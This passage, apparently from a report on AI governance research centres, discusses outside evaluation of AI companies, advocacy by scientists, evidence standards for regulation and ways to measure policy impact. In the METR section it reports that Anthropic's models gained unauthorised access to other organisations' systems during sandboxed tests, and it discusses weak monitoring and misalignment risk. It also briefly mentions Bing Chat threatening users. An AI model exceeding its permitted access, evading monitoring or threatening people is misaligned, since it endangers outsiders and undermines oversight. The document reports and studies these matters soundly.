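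Deciding which research is worth doing appears to be harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two safety proposals as experts would. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, November 2026).

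So a funder or official choosing between two safety projects should still ask an experienced person. That person will be fallible too, since a score of 77% means disagreeing with the label on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The labels are themselves experts' opinions, so a model that disagreed with one could conceivably be right. Choosing between proposals is closer to an adviser's job than reducing a sycophancy score is, but neither study tested how well people or models judge a law.

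### Law, institutions and effects on people

Much governance advice doesn't depend on what the newest model can do. Suppose a government is deciding whether patients should be able to sue when a chatbot gives them dangerous medical advice. It needs to know how its liability law works, how courts have treated similar products and what patients do with the advice, and access to an unreleased model wouldn't help it learn any of these.

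Winfield made a related argument to Times Higher Education about technical standards, which academics can help to write. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority can certify an aircraft without being able to build one, because the manufacturer shows that its parts and processes meet certain standards. Outside assessors also need access to what they are assessing, and Winfield said that although methods for assessing AI already existed, the level of opacity was "shocking".

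AI researchers more often worry about how people will use AI than about existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a University College London survey that they think is the largest of its kind. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% the effect on jobs and only 3% existential risk.

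The researchers' top three choices from a list of possible harms matched the British public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A criminologist or a labour economist can give useful advice on many of these problems without inside access to a company.

Somebody can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud, so the 3% figure doesn't show that researchers dismiss existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, which are central to the safety institutes' work. The survey is also more than two years old, and its response rate was low. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

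Critics of the centres also object that the survey may mainly show what worries people who have never seen a frontier model before its release, since about 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues partly answer this with a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, better access would make many advisers more hesitant, and officials should be wary of confident forecasts from anyone further away.

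Universities do less research on how AI affects people than this defence suggests, though they ought to be good at it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that studies with human participants are rare in published work on AI safety and ethics. They surveyed 93 researchers in the field, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence of AI's effects on people, which the International AI Safety Report has also called for. Their main obstacles to gathering this evidence were time, funding and finding participants.

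Technical researchers tended to value human studies less and to collaborate across disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and called a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably already interested in human research, so the wider field may be less enthusiastic.

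Research on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a system reached its answer, illustrates what human studies add. Experiments found that explanations could make people rely too much on the AI and make worse decisions, although engineers had assumed explanations would help. Inspecting the model more closely would not have revealed this, because the engineers were wrong about how users would respond.

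Some questions about users require a company's data, though. A university can pay volunteers to talk to a flattering chatbot and measure whether it changes their opinions, but the company would have to share its records for the university to find out how many customers talk to that chatbot for six hours a day.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent work shows what an outside body can learn when a company shares such records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the risk from misalignment in the company's models, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit several kinds of catastrophic harm.

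In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

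METR and Anthropic reached the same verdict for different reasons, which a government that read only the verdict would miss. The difference matters for policy because good safeguards might also contain the next model, whereas limited capability stops being reassuring as soon as a more capable model arrives.

Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A professor who studied only the published text, however carefully, would have formed too favourable an opinion of the monitoring.

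The reviewers discovered this without a large computing budget. They based their review solely on the internal report and described it as "relatively lightweight". This is evidence that outsiders can say something useful about a company's models without matching its resources. They do need the right document and enough experience to find its weak points. METR has tested models for AI companies for years, and few philosophy faculties could have written the same review.

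METR had much wider access for its November assessment. Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with its researchers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In the public risk report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

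METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report on the whole understated how much Anthropic's model development had sped up. METR's staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

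The public can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right about that danger, but Anthropic itself decided which details were dangerous, and readers now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

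METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though ETV Bharat notes that companies give it access to their models and free usage. A company could withdraw both if it disliked the results. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, but it did not use that right and asked for no redactions. In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had found that a previous Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later. One company's tolerance over a few months is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if a review threatened a major product launch.

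Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. During security tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet connection, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

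### Proposals for access

Strauss and colleagues propose giving different outsiders different amounts of data, as regulators do with data on some financial trades. For high-risk uses, a company would provide a secure feed of usage logs, records of how its systems operated and basic facts about each model version. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The logs would contain added statistical noise so that nobody could identify an individual user.

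Companies are unlikely to volunteer records that could be used against them in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore want a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who investigate their systems. American law similarly requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities and protects them from civil suits over reports they make in good faith.

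The companies have so far preferred to admit a few chosen evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot early in 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has since announced such an arrangement, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect it to give METR better terms than they had in October.

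Like AISI's testing, this access depends on the companies' consent. It also suits some centres much better than others. An evaluator inside Anthropic can investigate whether a new model might escape its developers' control, but a psychologist who wants to know whether chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier needs months of usage data from several companies, which METR's agreements were not designed to provide. Strauss and colleagues' plan would help her more, but it would produce the kind of evidence that companies have most reason to keep out of court.

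## Whether centres should advocate policies

Researchers at a centre with good evidence about AI can report only their findings, or they can also tell a government which rule to adopt. Many scientists fear that advocating a policy will reduce the public's trust in them. Researchers have tested whether it does several times, mostly for climate scientists, and the loss of trust appears to be small unless the advocacy is disruptive or partisan.

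### Three roles for an adviser

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A "science arbiter" answers factual questions from the people making a decision. An "honest broker" sets out the policies they could choose and what each would probably do. An "issue advocate" argues for one of those policies. A "pure scientist" publishes research without taking an interest in the decision, and so isn't giving advice.

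The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

Centres less often set out options. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford HAI and 16 co-authors called for a taxonomy of possible policies and a blueprint matching them to different conditions. Such a blueprint might list one set of measures to consider if AI-assisted cyber-attacks became common and another if they stayed rare.

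In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) urge governments to pursue 15 regulatory goals, including making developers register frontier systems and report serious incidents.

An honest broker can influence a decision almost as much as an advocate. If a centre gives a minister three ways to regulate chatbots for children and a ban isn't among them, the minister may never consider a ban.

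### Experiments on scientists who advocate

The case against advocacy starts from the idea that people with different politics can all believe a scientist if they think she would report an inconvenient result. Once she campaigns for a policy, its opponents have reason to suspect that she wants her findings to support it. They may then discount both her recommendation and her findings, and perhaps other scientists' findings too. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, adds the worry that colleagues will doubt an advocate's ability to do objective work.

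John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known test of the public's reaction in 2017. According to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a co-author's article in The Conversation, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post came in six versions, ranging from a report of recent evidence to a recommendation of a specific policy, such as limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations.

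Wilson's credibility did not noticeably decline in five of the six versions. It fell slightly when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

The test was mild because participants saw only a post promoting an interview, not the interview in which Wilson made his case. Eos also pointed out that people might have reacted differently to an institution, which matters because centres often publish under their own name. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

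The result for nuclear power suggests that people may object to the policy more than to advocacy itself. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) explored this in *Controversy matters*, with 2,453 Americans and four topics. Compared with only giving information, proposing a controversial solution lowered credibility on flu (a coefficient of −0.38), made almost no difference on climate change (−0.01) and raised credibility on severe weather (0.26). These figures come from their *Correction* (2019), which fixed errors in the original data. A centre therefore can't assume that a result for one AI policy will hold for another.

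Later experiments tested protest, which is more confrontational than most of what centres do. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others no scientist appeared. The data were about 38 times as likely if the scientist's involvement had no effect on trust in environmental scientists generally as if it had one. For trust in the individual scientist, the ratio was less than two, which is much weaker evidence. No version described a scientist who stayed away from protests, so the experiment couldn't show how much trust, if any, the scientist lost by supporting one.

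*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison by having each participant read about two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist. In the first study (491 people), the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. In the second (636 people), police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway, and the other scientist taught and organised lectures.

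Partisan advocacy reduced trust the most in these experiments. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, randomly assigned half of the participants to read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the losses of trust in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary.

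| What people read about | Trust in the scientist or journal | Trust in the wider group |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist who attends rallies (Thürmer and colleagues) | −0.15 (competence) | Not measured |
| A scientist arrested at a protest (Thürmer and colleagues) | −0.63 (expertise), −0.54 (credibility of findings) | −0.25 |
| *Nature* endorsing Biden, Trump supporters only (Zhang) | −0.85 (well informed), −0.63 (unbiased) | −0.13 and −0.16 |

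These losses started from a high level, with participants rating the non-activist scientist 6.2 for expertise on a seven-point scale and the arrested scientist 5.4. The endorsement affected behaviour, reducing the share of Trump supporters who asked to read *Nature*'s articles on Covid vaccines from 37% to about 23%. It barely raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal and changed few opinions of either candidate.

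Advocacy may not persuade the public much either. The scientist's involvement in the drilling protest did not reduce support for drilling. In an experiment on messages about AI's energy use, Brodeur found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But centres mostly try to persuade officials, whom none of these experiments tested.

How scientists present a recommendation also affects trust in them. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, ran experiments on three German disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves in residential areas. In each, a scientist in a news item recommended one of two opposite policies. As an "epistocrat", he presented the policy as something his research had proved. As an "honest broker", he presented it as one option and acknowledged that his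 discipline covered only part of the problem. The honest broker's style reduced the political divide in trust, mainly by raising trust among people who disliked the recommendation. The scientist recommended a policy in both versions, so this honest broker is closer to a modest advocate than to Pielke's honest broker.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries agree that scientists should engage more in policymaking. Americans are more divided. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

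A centre can probably recommend a law on AI without losing much public trust, provided that it keeps its evidence separate from its recommendation and stays out of elections. This is an inference from experiments on climate science, a subject that divided Americans politically more than AI did. The experiments also measured only perceived credibility. A researcher who has spent two years campaigning to license AI developers has less reason to look for evidence that licensing fails. That would reduce her warranted credibility, even if the public trusted her as much as before.

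### How much evidence a law needs

Some researchers want scientists to agree on the evidence before anyone presses for strong laws. Bommasani and co-authors, who proposed the blueprint in their 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued there that "highly committal" policies should respond to risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Politicians had made similar arguments that year. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill about the risks of advanced models, he said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

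In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) divides the scientific work behind a policy into three stages: generating evidence, synthesising it, and working out what experts agree on. He thinks the first two stages have institutions to carry them out, such as conferences and the International AI Safety Report, but the third has none. A minister can read hundreds of papers on a risk and still not know whether most experts think it is real.

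Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who meet repeatedly and reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and can include dissenting views in their report. Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to pilot a similar process. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he believes the conference has the standing to speak for the field.

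NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and many of their staff attend. Bommasani concedes this and thinks rules like those the conference already uses for reviewing papers could manage the conflict of interest. That seems optimistic, since a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, whereas a proposed law could affect a large share of attendees.

The IPCC's slow pace is another difficulty, since it has produced six main reports in 37 years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and that estimate is already far too low. A process that takes several years could work for lasting questions, such as how to measure bias, but not for disputes about what the newest models can do.

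Casper and colleagues object that waiting for strong evidence favours inaction, because existing evidence is incomplete in predictable ways. Companies publish what suits them, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, so researchers can train a model to avoid openly offensive statements while it still expresses subtler biases. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

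Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of their 15 goals and Britain only one, the creation of a governmental AI institute.

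They also accuse *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors, including Stanford HAI's Fei-Fei Li, had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose them. Its authors later added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without saying which. One author was a Meta vice-president, which officials should know when they weigh the article's call for caution about regulation.

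The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and co-authors applied their high standard only to highly committal policies. They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether governments should make such measures compulsory before they know more about the risks.

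On that question Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because a government can't learn much from incidents that companies are free to keep secret. But they underestimate how much process rules could burden companies. They describe the downside of registration as some extra paperwork, and respond to complaints about burdens by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Smaller companies have made fewer such promises. One of the 15 goals would also let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which could expose the company to large damages.

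Their historical comparison is weaker. They place recent statements about AI beside a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is very similar, but by 1965 researchers had good evidence that smoking caused cancer, so demanding more proof then was much less reasonable than demanding it for a harm that nobody has yet observed.

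### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt to inform governments about AI without recommending policies. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers, including researchers from GovAI, the Alan Turing Institute, Stanford and Berkeley. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and non-profits such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, also review the drafts.

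The Report relies on a few rules to keep evidence separate from recommendations. The panel may give only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the Report endorses any policy. The writers have full discretion over the text, so no government or company can veto a finding. The Report still has a link to government, because staff of Britain's AISI help run its secretariat.

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. They leave the choice to the reader. Several people on both sides of the argument about evidence worked on the Report. Bommasani, Casper and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their book *AI Snake Oil* that it is not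 meaningful to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

Readers can still treat the practices a text describes as recommendations, even when the text makes none. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the Report "highlights practical approaches" to reducing serious failures, such as testing models and committing in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a danger threshold. The Report only describes those practices, but a government looking for something to adopt will naturally start with the ones described at length.

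Bommasani calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but notes that it identifies only existing consensus and was not designed to create any. The Report also accepts sources that have not been peer reviewed if the writers judge them original, influential and open about their methods. That is sensible in a field where companies publish important results on their own websites, but it makes the Report depend heavily on the writers' judgement.

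Choosing which subjects to cover is also a judgement. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. A minister who read only the 2026 edition would learn much more about biological weapons than about software that discriminates against job applicants.

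### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Researchers who study discrimination and other present harms have long complained that talk of catastrophe distracts from their subject. The complaint grew louder in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such narratives "fearmongering" and a *Washington Post* report on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

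Critics on this side also say the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because warning about future models makes those models sound powerful without addressing harm the companies' current products may be doing.

Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason to treat a biased hiring tool as a smaller problem, and some institutions have set similar priorities. AISI's staff no longer work on bias, and the International AI Safety Report no longer covers it. Ethics researchers could reasonably conclude that governments increasingly regard their work as somebody else's job, although neither body said that bias was unimportant.

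Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether messages about catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks or five about benefits, or saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone.

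The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing these harms, by 0.18 points. In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

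An exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but objected to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". The study does count against the claim about public opinion. But parliamentary time and grant money are more limited than people's capacity to worry, so work on catastrophic risk could still displace other work. Reading five headlines is also far less exposure than years of news coverage. Finding out whether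 displacement has happened would require examining budgets and legislative timetables.

The two sides could support many of the same laws. Casper and colleagues designed their 15 goals to apply whatever risk a government has in mind. An incident-reporting rule, for example, could cover a chatbot that encourages a suicide as well as a model that escapes its developer's control. The disagreement matters more when money is short and a university has to choose between hiring a specialist in discrimination law and one in AI control.

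### Political hostility

A centre can also become politically controversial because of its subject, even if it advocates no policy. Bommasani contrasts two speeches by American vice-presidents. At the 2023 summit, Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in February 2025, J.D. Vance told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity.

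The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, was more exposed to political change than any university. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues wrote the next month that the institute might close as a result. The Commerce Department kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, dropping the word "safety" as Britain had done with its own institute.

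Bommasani proposes building scientific consensus somewhere that politicians don't control, which is one reason he prefers NeurIPS to the summits. He also fears for the United Nations panel after remarks Trump made to the UN in September 2025. A conference would have more freedom than the summits or the panel, but a NeurIPS statement in favour of regulation could well attract the same hostility. Judging by Zhang's experiment, a centre under attack from one party would probably lose the most trust by endorsing the other party.

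## What would show that advice made a difference

To keep its funding or answer politicians who call its work pointless, a centre needs to show that somebody acted differently because of its advice. Most centres offer weaker evidence, such as a publication list, a minister's thanks or a law that resembles their proposals. This evidence is weaker still if others were pushing for the same change.

### A scale of evidence

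Suppose a university AI ethics centre recommends that hospitals report serious errors by diagnostic software to the health regulator. The table lists five kinds of evidence that the recommendation mattered, ordered from easiest to hardest to obtain.

| Evidence | In the hospital example | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The centre publishes a paper | The advice existed on a known date | Perhaps no official read it |
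| Citation in a policy document | A ministry's consultation paper refers to it | Whoever drafted the document knew of the work | Officials may cite it to support a decision they had already made, or to reject it |
| Uptake | The regulator adopts a reporting rule | Somebody with power wanted what the centre wanted | Other people may have asked for the same rule |
| Changed conduct | Hospitals file reports | The rule has some force | Hospitals may report trivial errors and hide serious ones |
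| Better outcomes | Software harms fewer patients | Something made patients safer | The software may have improved for other reasons |

Outcome figures can even look worse at first. Recorded errors will probably rise in the first year of the rule because hospitals have only just begun to count them, and a careless reader could conclude that the rule had caused more errors.

Advice can also have an effect without leaving evidence at every step. When Michael Parker of Oxford advised the National Health Service on its contact-tracing app, he could have changed the design without anyone publishing or citing anything. A centre with few citations may do most of its work in meetings.

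The scale measures how far a change went, not who caused it. Many people besides the centre influence hospitals' conduct and patients' health, so the strongest evidence that a policy worked often does little to show that the centre was responsible.

### Counterfactual contribution

The credit a centre deserves depends on its counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so it makes sense to define the contribution as the probability of a change by some date with the centre's work, minus the probability without it.

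The numbers in this example are invented. A doctors' association is already campaigning for the hospital reporting rule, so without the centre the chance that the regulator adopts it within three years is 45%. The centre's paper and its meetings with officials raise the chance to 60%. Its counterfactual contribution is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. If the rule would spare 200 patients a year from a serious misdiagnosis, the centre's expected contribution is 0.15 × 200 = 30 patients spared a year.

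Suppose the regulator then adopts the rule. The centre can truthfully announce that its recommendation is in force, and a reader may credit it with all 200 patients. But the chance that the rule would have failed without the centre is only 15 ÷ 60, or one in four. (This assumes that the centre's advice never put anyone off.)

Credit is harder to divide when two centres give the same advice. If a second centre would have made the same case had the first stayed silent, removing either one leaves the chance of a rule at 60%, so each has a contribution of zero. But removing both takes the chance back to 45%. A funder who assessed them separately might close both and lose the 15 percentage points.

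Advice can also make a rule less likely, as when a centre persuades a minister to wait for better evidence. Whether that helps or harms depends on whether the rule was a good one.

### Process tracing

The 45% is the hardest number in the example to estimate. One approach is process tracing, which political scientists use to study the causes of a single event. The investigator checks dated drafts, meeting records and testimony for evidence of each link between the advice and the decision, and asks what else could have produced the same records.

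Suppose an AI ethics centre says it persuaded a regulator to add a reporting rule. If the regulator's draft of 3 March already contains the rule, and the centre first contacted officials on 10 March, the centre wasn't responsible for it. If the rule first appears in a draft of 20 March, the centre may have persuaded the regulator, but so may a doctors' association that lobbied it that week. The centre's case is much stronger if the new draft copies something peculiar to the centre's paper, such as an unusual definition of "serious error" or, better still, a mistake, because two people rarely make the same mistake independently.

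An official who says a paper changed her mind may be telling the truth, or she may want expert support for a decision she made on other grounds. Her statement is more credible if it embarrasses her, for example because she had publicly argued the opposite. Governments also keep many drafts and minutes secret, so outsiders often have to rely on the public versions of a bill without knowing what was discussed between one version and the next.

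### Impact case studies and citation databases

British universities already have to argue that their research made a difference. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), through which public funders grade university research, has included impact case studies since 2014. In each, a university describes a piece of research, a change outside academia and the evidence connecting them. Panels of academics and research users then grade the reach and significance of the change. Impact counted for a quarter of the overall result in 2021, and the grades affect how much public money a university receives.

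The REF's rules require the research to have made a distinct and material contribution, so that without it the change would not have happened or would have been much smaller. That is the right condition, but a panel has to judge it from a few pages that the university wrote, often with supporting letters from officials the university approached. The university also picks its best cases. A reader might learn that one recommendation became law but not that 30 others from the same department were not adopted, so the case studies can't show how often advice succeeds.

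Policy-citation databases are more systematic. Overton, one of the best known, collects documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and matches their references to academic papers. Within minutes, a centre or its critics can check whether any of these bodies cited its work. But some of the citations may come from think tanks allied with the centre, and laws rarely have footnotes, so citation counts can miss influence on legislation.

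A count of citations in official documents can also include some that no official chose. For example, one California legislative analysis quotes a report by academics at length, but most of the quotations come from a letter by the bill's supporters that the analysis reproduces.

### Delay and harms that never happen

Advice can take years to have an effect. The 2021 REF accepted research published as early as 2000, so a university could have about two decades to show a result. A funder who reviews a centre after three years may close it too early, but if the centre always asks for more time, the funder can never conclude that its advice failed. It would help if centres said in advance what they expected to see by the next review, such as their definition appearing in a consultation or a developer running their test.

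A centre may instead have sped up a change that was coming anyway. If the regulator in the invented example would certainly have adopted the reporting rule three years later, adopting it early spares at most 600 patients, however long the rule stays in force.

It is particularly hard to show that advice prevented harm. If a safety institute warns that a model could help somebody make a weapon, the developer adds a safeguard and no attack follows, the warning may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have been planning one. A dated record that testers got dangerous instructions out of a model before its release, and could not after the developer changed it, is more useful evidence. It shows that the testers helped remove a weakness, though not that anyone would have exploited it.

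These difficulties make it hard to check advisers' own claims of success, such as Russell's about the EU's AI Act. People who take part in a negotiation often know things that no document records, but they also tend to remember their own meetings better than other people's.

### Gender Shades

One academic audit has much better evidence of its effect than most, because researchers measured the same products before and after it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that labels photographed faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

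Existing collections of test photographs were little use for finding racial differences, since 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers split the scale in half to form darker and lighter groups.

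In April and May 2017, the three products labelled between 88% and 94% of all faces correctly, but they mislabelled between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

The African portraits were of lower quality on average, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African portraits alone, because those were consistent in quality and showed members with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

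They sent the results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, and the public learned the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos.

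| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software got roughly 56 of them wrong at first and about four wrong later, a change far too large to be chance. The products also improved overall, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies didn't make them fairer by increasing errors on everyone else.

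In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's software still did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the named companies' software had done the year before, though neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This is evidence against the rival explanation that all facial-analysis software was getting better, because general progress should have helped Amazon and Kairos too.

However, the comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the first audit, so Kairos already knew about the problem.

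The companies' own statements provide some of the missing evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. A company has some reason to flatter a critic, but it would be odd to point customers to a study of its product's failures if the study had nothing to do with the update. Face++ made no such statement, at least in English.

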